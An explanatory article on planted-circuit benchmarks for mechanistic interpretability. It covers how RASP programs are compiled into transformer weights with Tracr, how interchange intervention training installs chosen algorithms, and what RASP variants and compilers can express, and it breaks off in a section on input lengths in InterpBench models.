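# Which algorithms planted-circuit benchmarks can represent, and how this biases their choice of tasks

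## Models built with a known algorithm inside

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to recover the algorithm a neural network runs from its weights and internal activity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. The networks studied are mostly transformers, the design behind today's language models. Training sets their weights automatically and nobody writes down the algorithm, so researchers have no known correct answer against which to check a proposed explanation.

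Some researchers therefore put an algorithm they chose into the weights of a small transformer and check whether an interpretability method recovers it. The algorithm is called a planted circuit, and a collection of such models for scoring methods is called a suite. Only some algorithms can be planted. Most of those in existing suites are short symbolic programs over a handful of tokens, which are very different from what a language model does with a page of text.

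### Why an answer key helps

One of the best-studied explanations of a real model concerns GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which of its parts do this. Other researchers then scored automatic methods by how well they recovered this explanation. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) measured how often the output changed when they replaced a component's activity with its activity from a different sentence. Some components outside the published explanation mattered more than some inside it. Replacing the activity of one component that the original study had not examined changed the output 99.9% of the time. So if an automatic method disagrees with the published explanation, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

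In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare developing interpretability tools without a known mechanism to test them on to developing a microscope without a well-understood object to look at. A planted circuit is meant to provide that known mechanism.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position it keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Every layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original encoding and the results of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless a layer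 deletes it.

Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. An attention layer contains one or more attention heads, and these are the only parts that move information between positions. If $x$ is a matrix with one residual stream vector per row, a head adds to the stream

$$A\,x\,W_{OV}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(x\,W_{QK}\,x^{\top}\right).$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines a score for every pair of positions. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The resulting matrix $A$, the attention pattern, determines how much each position reads from every other, while $W_{OV}$ determines what is copied. Using separate matrices for these two steps makes it convenient to set the model's weights by hand.

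An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. With enough units, it can approximate almost any function of the information already at that position.

A circuit is the subset of these components, and of the connections between them, that carries out a given task.

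### A three-line program

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer's attention and MLP layers. A RASP program builds sequences with one value per position, starting from `tokens` and `indices` (the position numbers, from 0). Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. To use values from other positions, a program needs `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares pairs of positions and returns a selector, a table of which positions each position reads from. For each position, `aggregate` then averages a sequence's values over the selected positions.

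The program `frac_prevs` uses all of this in three lines. It computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x, it runs as follows. "So far" includes the current token.

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions selected by `prevs` | `frac_prevs` |
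|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

Weiss and colleagues needed a running fraction to check whether brackets are balanced. The fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones must never fall below zero, and must equal zero at the end. `frac_prevs`, which computes this kind of fraction, has since become the standard small example in this literature.

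### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, without producing the actual weights. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that produces the weights from a restricted form of RASP in six steps.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph. For `frac_prevs` the nodes are `tokens`, `indices`, `is_x`, `prevs` and `frac_prevs`, and each points to the nodes that depend on it.
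2. It works out which values each node can take. That is possible because the user fixes a finite vocabulary and a maximum length in advance. With two tokens and a length of 3, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately. `is_x` becomes a small MLP. The `select` and `aggregate` lines become one attention head, with the selector in $W_{QK}$ and the averaged quantity in $W_{OV}$.
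4. It assigns these pieces to layers. The head needs `is_x`, so it has to come after the MLP. But the architecture always opens with an attention layer, so the first attention layer does nothing, the first MLP layer computes `is_x`, the second attention layer computes `frac_prevs`, and the second MLP layer does nothing either.
5. It lays out the residual stream, giving every variable dimensions of its own that no other variable shares.
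6. It writes out the weight matrices in the form that ordinary transformer code expects, except that it leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most real models.

The third step has to reconcile RASP selectors with softmax. A selector either selects a position or doesn't, and may select none, while softmax produces graded weights that must sum to 1. Tracr handles this by multiplying the scores by 100 and putting a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of every input. When that token serves only as a fallback, a selected position scores 100, the special token 50 and an unselected position 0. After the softmax, the special token gets about $e^{-50}$ times the weight of a selected position, which is negligible. If no position is selected, the special token has the highest score and gets almost all the weight. At position 2 in the example, the head therefore puts almost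 exactly 1/3 of its weight on each of x, a and c.

The finished model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. As Lindner and colleagues label them, five encode the position (0 to 4), six encode the token (a, b, c, x, the beginning-of-sequence token and a padding token), and one always holds the constant 1. These 12 encode the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. At the position of "a" in the example, the residual stream starts with a 1 in the dimensions for token a, position 1 and the constant, and zeros everywhere else. The MLP leaves `is_x` at 0 there, and the attention head writes 1/2 into `frac_prevs`. The model's output is the value in `frac_prevs`.

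The correct circuit is known by construction. It contains one MLP and one attention head, so a method that includes the idle first attention layer has made a mistake.

A compiled model looks unlike anything that training would produce. Most of its weights are zero, and each variable has its own labelled slot. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more natural by using gradient descent to learn a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For `frac_prevs`, they got from 14 dimensions down to 6 with no loss of performance. A compressed sorting model also sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The original had stored each token's target position as a choice among separate slots, while the compressed model seems to have stored it as a single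 number. Even this fairly restricted kind of training changed the computation, so the known algorithm no longer accurately described the model.

### Training an algorithm in

A second method starts with an ordinary transformer and trains it until its internals match a chosen algorithm. A model can produce correct outputs without this match, as a small example in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows.

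The chosen algorithm is logical AND. It stores the first input in a variable $V_1$ and the second in $V_2$, and returns true when both are true. The network has two hidden units. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b,$$

and answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. It gets all four possible inputs right. Now run it on (false, true), but overwrite $h_1$ with the value it has on (true, false). In the algorithm, the same swap puts a true $V_1$ beside a true $V_2$, so the answer should be true. The network gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and answers false. So $h_1$ does not do the job of $V_1$, although no ordinary test of the network would reveal it.

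This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. It runs the model on one input, the base, while replacing a component's activation with the one it has on another input, the source. The example has 32 possible swaps, counting both variables and every ordered pair of inputs. The network fails 6 of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

Geiger and colleagues turned the test into a training method. Write $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ for the output of model $M$ on base $b$ when component $V$ has its value from source $s$. Let $M^H$ be the chosen algorithm, $M^L$ the network, and $\Pi(V^H)$ the part of the network that is supposed to play the role of variable $V^H$. Interchange intervention training (IIT) minimises

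$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\left(\mathrm{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\right).$$

The network should output after a swap whatever the algorithm would output after the corresponding swap. One training update of this kind fully repairs the AND network. Geiger and colleagues also prove that if the loss reaches zero, the algorithm is a faithful higher-level description of the network under all such swaps.

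That guarantee covers only the components that someone has matched to a variable. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap with a three-node network that should compute $3x + 2$, where only one node belongs to the circuit. Suppose the output is the sum of the three nodes, the circuit node computes $3x + 2$, and the other two compute $x$ and $-x$. The other two cancel, so the outputs are right and every swap of the circuit node gives the predicted result. But swapping either of the other two changes the answer. An interpretability method could reasonably report them as part of the mechanism, but this would count as an error under the answer key.

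Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) closes the gap with a second loss. It picks a component $V^L$ that matches nothing in the algorithm, swaps its activation, and demands that the output stay at the correct answer $y_b$ for the base input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\left(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\right).$$

A third loss asks for correct answers when there is no swap at all:

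$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{behaviour}} = \sum_{b} \mathrm{Loss}\left(y_b,\ M^L(b)\right).$$

Gupta and colleagues mostly used Tracr's compiled models, including `frac_prevs`, as $M^H$ and trained new transformers to match them. They gave the new models up to four heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, so that some heads would fall outside the circuit. When they trained with the IIT loss but without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit regularly affected the output. Adding the strictness loss nearly eliminated this effect. The trained models' weights also look far more natural than Tracr's. For `frac_prevs`, the KL divergence between the model's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained model (0 means identical) was 0.16 for SIIT and 6.87 for Tracr.

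The known circuit in these models is a somewhat less reliable ground truth than a compiled one, as `frac_prevs` shows. It needed a strictness weight of 10, while the other models in the main evaluation used 1 or less. Even so, swapping a single component outside the circuit moved the output by 0.05 or more in up to 9% of cases. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components at once with their average activations, virtually no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original and 84.1% stayed within 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. They plausibly attribute this to the network being pushed into states it never normally enters when so much is replaced at once. But the strictness loss also tolerates a constant contribution from outside components, and swapping one component at a time cannot detect two that compensate for each other. To address this second problem, they changed the procedure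 for later models to swap a random subset of the outside components together, half of them on average.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

When somebody remarks that an algorithm "can't be planted", they could mean any of four things.

A transformer can represent an algorithm if some setting of its weights carries out that algorithm. This depends on the architecture, not on RASP or Tracr.

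RASP cannot express everything a transformer can compute. For example, Weiss and colleagues' solution for checking nested brackets of two types relies on picking the single best match among many positions. A real transformer can do this with softmax, but RASP has no operation for it, so they had to analyse the task as if the language had one more operator. Still, a short RASP program is good evidence that a transformer can easily represent an algorithm. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) relies on this when it uses a restricted version of RASP to study which tasks transformers learn.

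Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that sorts a list with repeated items. Its selector combines several conditions, roughly "smaller, or equal and earlier", and the Tracr compiler does not accept such combinations. Lindner and colleagues instead added a small multiple of the position to each item, so that no two were equal, and then sorted as if there were no repeats. The compiled model returns the right list, but its algorithm differs from the original program's. When a paper reports that a compiler handles a task, it is worth checking which algorithm was compiled.

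Whether training can install an algorithm is a different question from whether a network would learn it unaided, though people often confuse the two. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to sort, models with one layer fewer than the RASP solution requires still averaged 99.0% accuracy. Their fairly even attention patterns suggest that these models counted how often each symbol occurred and used the counts to produce the sorted list. With an extra loss that pushed attention towards the pattern in the RASP program, a network of the prescribed size learned something close to the intended algorithm, with over 99% accuracy. Kwon and Rager (2024) summarise a conjecture about unaided training in their course notes, *RASP*. It holds that training tends to find a solution that works on longer inputs when the task has a short program in the restricted language, one transformer can solve it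 at every length, and the training data rule out simpler shortcuts. This would help identify which algorithms networks learn easily, but it doesn't settle which ones researchers can install with SIIT.

The answer to all four questions is yes for `frac_prevs`, which makes it a good teaching example but a poor guide to where the limits are. A yes to a later question doesn't require a yes to the earlier ones, because training can put an algorithm into a model without using RASP or Tracr. For example, Gupta and colleagues trained in a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for "Mary" and "John", which they coded by hand.

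*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that the researcher supplies the high-level model that a network imitates in interchange intervention training. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to program a strong language model or a translation system in RASP, because nobody can write such a system in any programming language. Yet these are the systems interpretability researchers most want to explain. An algorithm gets into a suite only if somebody understands it well enough to specify it and has a working way to put it into weights. This leaves open which algorithms are excluded and whether methods that score well on the included ones would also work on the rest.

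## Which algorithms RASP and its compilers can express

RASP can decide whether a string contains an even number of a's, a task known as parity, by counting the a's and taking the remainder after dividing by two. Tracr can compile that program for any maximum input length the user fixes in advance. But C-RASP, a later version of RASP that follows real transformers more closely, cannot express parity, and transformers trained on short strings tend to get longer ones wrong. Whether an algorithm can be expressed therefore depends on the language, the compiler and the input lengths.

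### Limits of the language

RASP has no loops. Each line of a program becomes at most one transformer layer, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the model cannot repeat a step until some condition holds. RASP has no real branching either. A program can imitate an if-statement, but the model then computes both outcomes at every position and picks one afterwards. Tracr's program for checking several types of brackets contains a `for` loop over the types, but Python runs that loop while building the program, so a model for two types contains the same computation twice.

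Part of this limit applies to transformers in general. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* notes that no transformer, however large, can choose the next token in a single pass if doing so takes computation that grows as the cube of the input length.

A RASP selector also either selects a token or doesn't, so it can't describe a head that puts 70% of its weight on one token and 30% on another. Lindner and colleagues list this as a limit of RASP, and add that it can't model components that raise or lower the probability of a next token. The restriction to binary selectors was a choice, since Weiss and colleagues had already sketched an extension with numeric attention.

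In other respects, RASP overstates what transformers can do. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) point out three assumptions that real transformers don't meet. RASP assumes that attention gives exactly zero weight to unselected positions, whereas softmax always gives them some. It lets a selector compare two positions by any rule, whereas a real head has to compute its scores as dot products. It also assumes that an MLP layer can compute any computable function. A RASP program therefore doesn't quite prove that an ordinary transformer can do the task, and a compiler has to work around these differences.

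### Why one attention head cannot compute "A or B"

Tracr closes much of the gap by restricting a selector's inputs. In an attention head, the reading position supplies a query, and each position it might read from supplies a key. Tracr requires both to be categorical variables, which have a separate dimension for each possible value. The matrix $W_{QK}$ can then encode any comparison between the two variables as a truth table, with a 1 for each pair of query and key values that satisfies the condition and a 0 for every other pair.

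If a key were stored as a single number, the attention score for a given query would be a linear function of the key. The highest score would then go to the largest or smallest key, and the head could not select the positions where the key equals an intermediate value, such as 3. `frac_prevs` outputs a single number, so an MLP would have to sort its values into categories before a later head could use them to select positions.

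Tracr also rejects most selectors that combine two conditions. One example is the program for sorting a list with repeated items, which Tracr could not compile as written. An item's place in the sorted list is the number of items that are smaller, or equal and earlier. In the list 4, 7, 7, 4, 7, nothing is larger than 7, so for the middle 7 the condition amounts to "smaller or earlier".

Each of the two conditions is easy to turn into scores of 1 and 0. The obvious way to combine them is to add the scores and then, as Tracr always does, multiply by 100 before the softmax:

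| Position | Token | Smaller? | Earlier? | Summed score | Weight wanted | Weight obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | yes | yes | 2 | 1/3 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 7 | no | yes | 1 | 1/3 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 7 (the query) | no | no | 0 | 0 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 4 | yes | no | 1 | 1/3 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 7 | no | no | 0 | 0 | almost 0 |

Position 0 satisfies both conditions, so its score after scaling is 200, compared with 100 for positions 1 and 3. The softmax then gives it about $e^{100}$ times the weight of either. Dropping the factor of 100 doesn't help, because the weights would be roughly 0.50, 0.18, 0.07, 0.18 and 0.07, and positions 2 and 4, which should get nothing, would share about 13% of the total.

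Could a cleverer choice of weights work? Keep the query fixed as a 7 at position 2. If tokens and positions occupy separate dimensions of the residual stream, the score of any key is a sum of two parts,

$$\text{score} = f(\text{token}) + g(\text{position}),$$

and the same $f$ and $g$ have to work for every list. Suppose first that positions 1 and 3 both hold a 4. Both are smaller than 7, so the head should weight them equally. That requires $f(4) + g(1) = f(4) + g(3)$, and hence $g(1) = g(3)$. Now suppose both hold a 7. The head should select only the earlier one, which requires $f(7) + g(1) > f(7) + g(3)$, and hence $g(1) > g(3)$. No choice of weights satisfies both.

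Lindner and colleagues prove a general version of this for two selectors whose queries and keys are four variables in separate dimensions. Sharpened attention can compute the "or" of these selectors only if one selector is constant, or if each condition splits into a test on the query alone and a test on the key alone. They leave open whether "or" always works in the second case.

A head can compute "and" and "not", but combining them does not produce "or". For "and", the summed score is 2 only where both conditions hold, and the beginning-of-sequence token scores 1.5, so the head falls back to it when no position reaches 2. Flipping the signs gives "not". In ordinary logic, "A or B" is equivalent to "not (not A and not B)". Here, "not A and not B" scores 0 where neither condition holds and −1 or −2 elsewhere, so flipping the signs again gives 0, 1 and 2, the same scores as for "and".

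Tracr does accept a combined condition if both parts compare the same two variables, as in "the same letter or the next letter of the alphabet", because the combination fits into a single truth table. When the variables differ, a programmer can first merge them into a product variable, which has one value for every combination. For example, a variable for "token and position" lets one truth table express any condition on the two together, including the one for sorting.

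Combining two variables into a product variable makes the model larger because their dimensions multiply, so ten tokens and ten positions need 100 dimensions instead of 20. An MLP also has to build the product variable before the attention head can use it. Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate this step for these two reasons. In a benchmark suite, the extra MLP would change the ground truth, since a correct explanation of the model would have to include a component that corresponds to no line of the original program.

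A transformer can also avoid the problem by using more heads. The number of positions that satisfy "A or B" is the number that satisfy A, plus the number that satisfy B, minus the number that satisfy both. For the middle 7, that is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, which is its correct place in the sorted list, counting from 0. An attention head can only average, but Tracr already recovers counts from averages. The head attends equally to the beginning-of-sequence token, where it reads a 1, and to the $w$ selected positions, where it reads 0s. Its output is therefore $1/(1+w)$, from which the next MLP recovers $w$. With three such heads, a transformer can count the positions that satisfy "A or B", which it cannot do with one. Yang and Chiang use the same counting identity to prove that conditions involving two positions add nothing to C-RASP.

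Lindner and colleagues don't consider the restriction severe, since they wrote a program for every task in the original RASP paper. This is only mildly reassuring, because Weiss and colleagues chose those tasks to show what RASP does well.

### Later versions of RASP

C-RASP, or Counting RASP, replaces `select` and `aggregate` with one operation that counts how many positions, up to and including the current one, satisfy a condition. Programs can add, subtract and compare these counts, and can combine true-or-false values with any logical operation. These operations are enough for the earlier test for balanced brackets. A program counts the opening and closing brackets so far, marks a violation wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and then counts the violations.

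This restriction makes exact compilation possible. A head that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far, including the special first token, turns a count $C$ at position $i$ (numbering from 1) into $C/(i+1)$. Two counts at the same position have the same divisor, so the model can compare them without undoing the division. Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program has an equivalent transformer with ordinary softmax attention and layer normalisation. The transformer works at every input length and needs no information about positions except that each position sees only itself and earlier ones. It needs at most as many layers as the depth to which counts are nested. That depth is two for the bracket program, which counts violations that themselves depend on counts. Tracr needs a maximum length and leaves out layer normalisation, and its MLPs are partly approximations. But Tracr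 is working software, while Yang and Chiang published a construction and suggested that somebody implement it.

C-RASP cannot match brackets of two types, because that requires remembering the order in which they opened. Yang and Chiang also doubt that it can tell whether a string contains two a's in a row. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of C-RASP that adds counts over a window a fixed distance back and tests of a position's remainder after division. This version can easily detect two a's in a row, but it still cannot compute parity or recognise that a string ends in a b followed only by e's. Transformers also fail to learn these two tasks reliably, which is some evidence that C-RASP can express roughly the tasks that transformers can learn.

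In B-RASP, or Boolean RASP, all values are true or false, and each attention operation reads from exactly one position. In 2023 Angluin, Chiang and Yang proved that it recognises exactly the star-free languages, the sets of strings one can describe with "and", "or", "not" and concatenation but without unlimited repetition. It can detect two a's in a row but cannot check balanced brackets. The basic version of C-RASP can check balanced brackets, though it apparently cannot detect two a's in a row. Neither language contains the other, and neither can express parity. Which tasks count as possible can therefore depend on the type of attention a theorem assumes.

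RASP-L is meant to describe what transformers learn rather than what they can represent. It limits variables to small integers. Programs may compare position numbers and step to the next or previous one, but not do any other arithmetic with them. This restriction exists because, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* reports, trained models often fail to learn position arithmetic robustly. The conjecture mentioned earlier links short RASP-L programs to success on inputs longer than the training examples, provided that the training data rule out simpler shortcuts.

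The experiments fit the conjecture fairly well. A model trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens could count upwards from one given number to another almost perfectly at 100 tokens, and models trained on sequences of up to 60 or more could do so at 150. Models generalised to longer strings much better when copying strings with no repeated tokens than when copying strings with repeats. That makes sense, because without repeats a model can find the current token's earlier occurrence and copy the token after it. Models could also find the most frequent token in strings longer than those they were trained on, but they did worse when they had to write out intermediate steps that no short RASP-L program can produce.

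The conjecture concerns only whether a model succeeds on longer inputs. It doesn't establish which program the network contains, because a model might succeed in some other way. The conjecture is also hard to apply in advance, because finding the shortest RASP-L program that fits a set of examples is probably intractable. And since RASP-L's exclusions were chosen partly in response to observed failures, its agreement with other training results is less impressive than if the language had been fixed beforehand.

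In *ALTA* (2024), Peter Shaw and colleagues introduced a language and compiler of the same name that allows loops. It compiles programs to a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of using a stack of different ones. With it, they built models that compute parity and add numbers of any length without writing down intermediate steps. The ban on loops comes from having a fixed stack of layers, so changing the architecture can remove it.

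### What the theorems assume

Chain of thought is another way to get a loop. The model generates intermediate tokens and takes them as input before answering, so each new token gives it another pass through all its layers.

C-RASP can express parity if the model can write intermediate tokens before it answers. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives a construction that accepts strings with an even number of a's. The model writes a "step" token as long as the number of a's minus twice the number of steps is above zero, and an "accept" token when the difference is exactly zero. With four a's, it writes two steps and accepts. With three a's, the difference goes from 3 to 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the model rejects the string. C-RASP can express these rules because they need only counts.

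Jiang and colleagues use the same idea to simulate a machine with a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. They do this by writing a token for every step and reading the counters off the token counts. Such a machine is Turing-complete, which means that it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, given unlimited time and memory. Earlier proofs that transformers with chain of thought are Turing-complete relied on hard attention, which ignores all but the highest-scoring positions. Theirs uses softmax, but multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the input length so that a head can still focus on a few positions in a long input.

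| Source | Result | Attention | Precision | Position information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Chiang | Every C-RASP program has an equivalent transformer | Softmax | Exact real numbers | None |
| Yang and Chiang | Every transformer of this kind has an equivalent C-RASP program | Softmax | A fixed number of bits | None, or sinusoidal if C-RASP can also test remainders of positions |
| Jiang and colleagues | Turing-complete with chain of thought, for strings of a single repeated letter | Softmax, scaled with length | Finitely many bits per weight | None |
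| Jiang and colleagues | Turing-complete with chain of thought, for all strings | Softmax, scaled with length | Finitely many bits per weight | A specially designed relative encoding |

The two results by Yang and Chiang don't establish an exact match between C-RASP and transformers, because they make different assumptions about precision. The first needs fractions such as $1/(i+1)$ to stay exact however long the input is, while the second applies to models that round. For models whose precision grows slowly with input length, the best upper bound Yang and Chiang cite is TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve by counting and comparing with thresholds. TC⁰ includes multiplying whole numbers, which they suspect C-RASP cannot do. The power of a single pass lies somewhere between C-RASP and TC⁰.

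Position information matters just as much. Without it, the construction by Jiang and colleagues fails on tasks as simple as recognising palindromes, because counts alone don't preserve enough about the order of the letters. They prove that any task C-RASP can do, even with chain of thought, is also possible for a simple machine that reads the input once and stores only its current state. For inputs of up to $n$ letters, the number of states this machine needs grows only as a power of $n$. Matching brackets of two types takes far more states, because $k$ opening brackets can form $2^k$ different sequences and the machine would need a separate state for each. To fix this, Jiang and colleagues propose a relative encoding, a rule that adjusts attention according to the positions of the two tokens involved. They use the same rule for every computation, but it depends on the binary digits of the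 position number and is very different from the encodings in ordinary language models.

The construction is also very slow. Before any computation starts, the model adds filler tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes where the first letter of the alphabet occurs in the input. For an input of $m$ tokens, this takes a length of at least $2^{m+1}$, so a 20-token input has to grow to more than two million tokens. The theorem shows that softmax doesn't rule out any computation in principle, but it doesn't show what a model can do in a realistic number of steps. Jiang and colleagues leave efficiency to later work.

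They also prove that an idealised learning procedure, which prefers small and simple transformers, would eventually find a solution that works at all lengths. Real training works differently, so they ran experiments on tasks such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplications. Models trained on inputs of up to 100 tokens stayed above 99.6% accuracy on inputs of up to 300 tokens when numbers were written as repeated letters. When numbers were written in binary, the models scored 100% with the special encoding, but without it their accuracy on inputs longer than 100 tokens never exceeded 0.4%.

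### A SAT solver that outgrew Tracr

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, encountered Tracr's limits while trying to build a transformer that solves 3-SAT problems. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. The planned model works by chain of thought, assuming a value for one variable, writing down whatever follows, and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction.

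The construction represents a clause over $p$ variables as a vector of $2p$ zeros and ones that records which variables appear in it and whether they are negated. A second vector of the same length records which literals the current assignment has not made false. The dot product of the two is the number of literals in the clause that could still be true. If $x_1$ is false and $x_2$ is true, only $x_3$ remains in the example clause, so the dot product is 1 and the model can deduce that $x_3$ must be true. If $x_3$ were already false, the dot product would be 0 and the model would have found a contradiction. Attention computes dot products, so one head can check every clause at once.

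Tracr has no good way to store such a list. Each Tracr variable is either numerical, holding a single number, or categorical, holding one of a set of separate values. In a puzzle with 20 variables, each can be true, false or unassigned, so a single categorical variable for the whole assignment would need $3^{20}$ values, about 3.5 billion. A programmer could split the list into many small variables, but a Tracr selector accepts only one variable as its query and one as its key, and this construction often needs several at once. Pan and colleagues also objected to the size of the compiled models. Tracr gives every position its own dimension, and for an operation on two position variables it builds a lookup table whose number of parameters grows as the cube of the input length, which is at least 320 tokens for a 20-variable puzzle.

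They describe these as inconveniences and limitations that they met in a preliminary attempt, and they make no claim that Tracr could never do the job. Their response was to write another compiler, PARAT, in which every variable is an array with as many columns as the programmer wants. It stores a position as one number and solves the straight-line problem by adding squares. To find the previous token, position $i$ uses the query $((i-1)^2,\ i-1,\ 1)$ and position $j$ offers the key $(-1,\ 2j,\ -j^2)$. Their dot product is

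$$-(i-1)^2 + 2j(i-1) - j^2 = -\big((i-1)-j\big)^2,$$

which is highest exactly when $j = i-1$. Three numbers do the work of a separate dimension for every position.

The resulting solver has 7 layers with 5 heads each. Pan and colleagues tested it on 51 sets of 2,000 random puzzles with between 4 and 20 variables, and it answered all of them correctly. In theory it might need up to $p \cdot 2^{p+1}$ steps, or about 42 million for 20 variables. On the test puzzles it never needed more than $8p \cdot 2^{0.08p}$, or about 485 for 20 variables. The solver is in effect a planted circuit, far more elaborate than `frac_prevs`. PARAT still has no loops or branches that depend on computed values within a pass, and every step the solver takes is an exact logical rule.

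Pan and colleagues then tested whether transformers could learn the procedure from examples. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on half a million worked solutions each, using puzzles with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. Within those ranges the models gave the right answer more than 99% of the time, even on puzzles generated by a different method from the training set. Their accuracy collapsed on puzzles with more variables than they had trained on. The compiled transformer can handle at most 20 variables, but it perfectly solved puzzles on which the trained models failed. The trained models failed even though their training data included the tokens for all 20 variables, because Pan and colleagues had shuffled the variable names.

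## Short inputs and discrete variables

Pan and colleagues found Tracr's models too large for their SAT puzzles, which run to a few hundred tokens. Tracr sets no limit on input length, but its models grow quickly with the maximum input length and the number of values each variable can take. In practice, compiled models therefore read only a few tokens from a tiny vocabulary.

### What a longer input costs

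Tracr treats every variable as categorical unless the programmer marks it as numerical, so a variable with $n$ possible values normally takes up $n$ dimensions, where one is 1 and the rest are 0 (one-hot encoding). `frac_prevs` has 14 dimensions for inputs of four tokens and needs one more for each additional token, so inputs of 1,000 tokens would need 1,010.

Functions of two variables need far more hidden units. Suppose a program has computed each token's place in a sorted list and must now compute how far the token has to move, which depends on its current position and its target position. For such a function, Lindner and colleagues use an MLP whose first layer encodes every pair of values and whose second layer looks up the answer for the pair that is present. The hidden unit for the pair (3, 7) can add the dimension for "current position 3" to the one for "target position 7" and subtract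 1. After the non-linear step, which turns negative numbers into 0, the unit outputs 1 if both values are present and 0 otherwise.

With $n$ positions, this takes $n^2$ hidden units. Each unit has a weight for every input dimension, including the $2n$ that hold the two variables, so the first weight matrix has at least $2n^3$ entries.

| Positions | Dimensions per position variable | Hidden units for a function of two | Entries in the first weight matrix |
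|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 2 billion |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 2 quadrillion |

Nearly all of these entries are zero, but ordinary transformer code stores and multiplies them anyway. The task itself isn't hard, since a network that stored both positions as plain numbers could subtract one from the other with two hidden units.

### How Tracr handles numbers

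A numerical variable such as `is_x` saves space in the residual stream, but an MLP still applies functions to it by a kind of lookup. The MLP sorts the number into a bucket and outputs the value for that bucket. Every value that can occur is known at compile time, so the compiler can place the buckets around those values.

The number of values a variable can take also grows with input length. `frac_prevs` can take 5 values on inputs of up to 3 tokens, 33 on inputs of up to 10, 3,045 on inputs of up to 100 and 304,193 on inputs of up to 1,000. If a later line applied an irregular function to this fraction, computing it exactly for inputs of up to 1,000 tokens could require about 300,000 buckets, and the closest values would be about a millionth apart.

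Each format also limits what an attention head can do. A Tracr head cannot match on numerical variables, since its queries and keys must be categorical. It can average numerical values, but it can pass on a category only if it never attends to more than one token at a time. Averaging "a" and "c" would give half of each, which is not a valid category.

One-hot encoding also places all values the same distance apart. The vectors for any two positions are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so position 3 is no closer to position 4 than to position 400. Values encoded as a single number do have order and distance, but only along one line. Tracr has no variable that spreads graded values over several dimensions, which a network would need to represent a compass direction, or a word whose meaning is close to some words and far from others.

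### The lengths and vocabularies in use

An early metadata list for INTERPBENCH on Hugging Face (Iván Arcuschin, *Update metadata*) covers 16 models trained from RASP programs. The maximum input length is 10 tokens for 14 of them, 5 for `frac_prevs`, and 15 for a model that removes consecutive duplicates.

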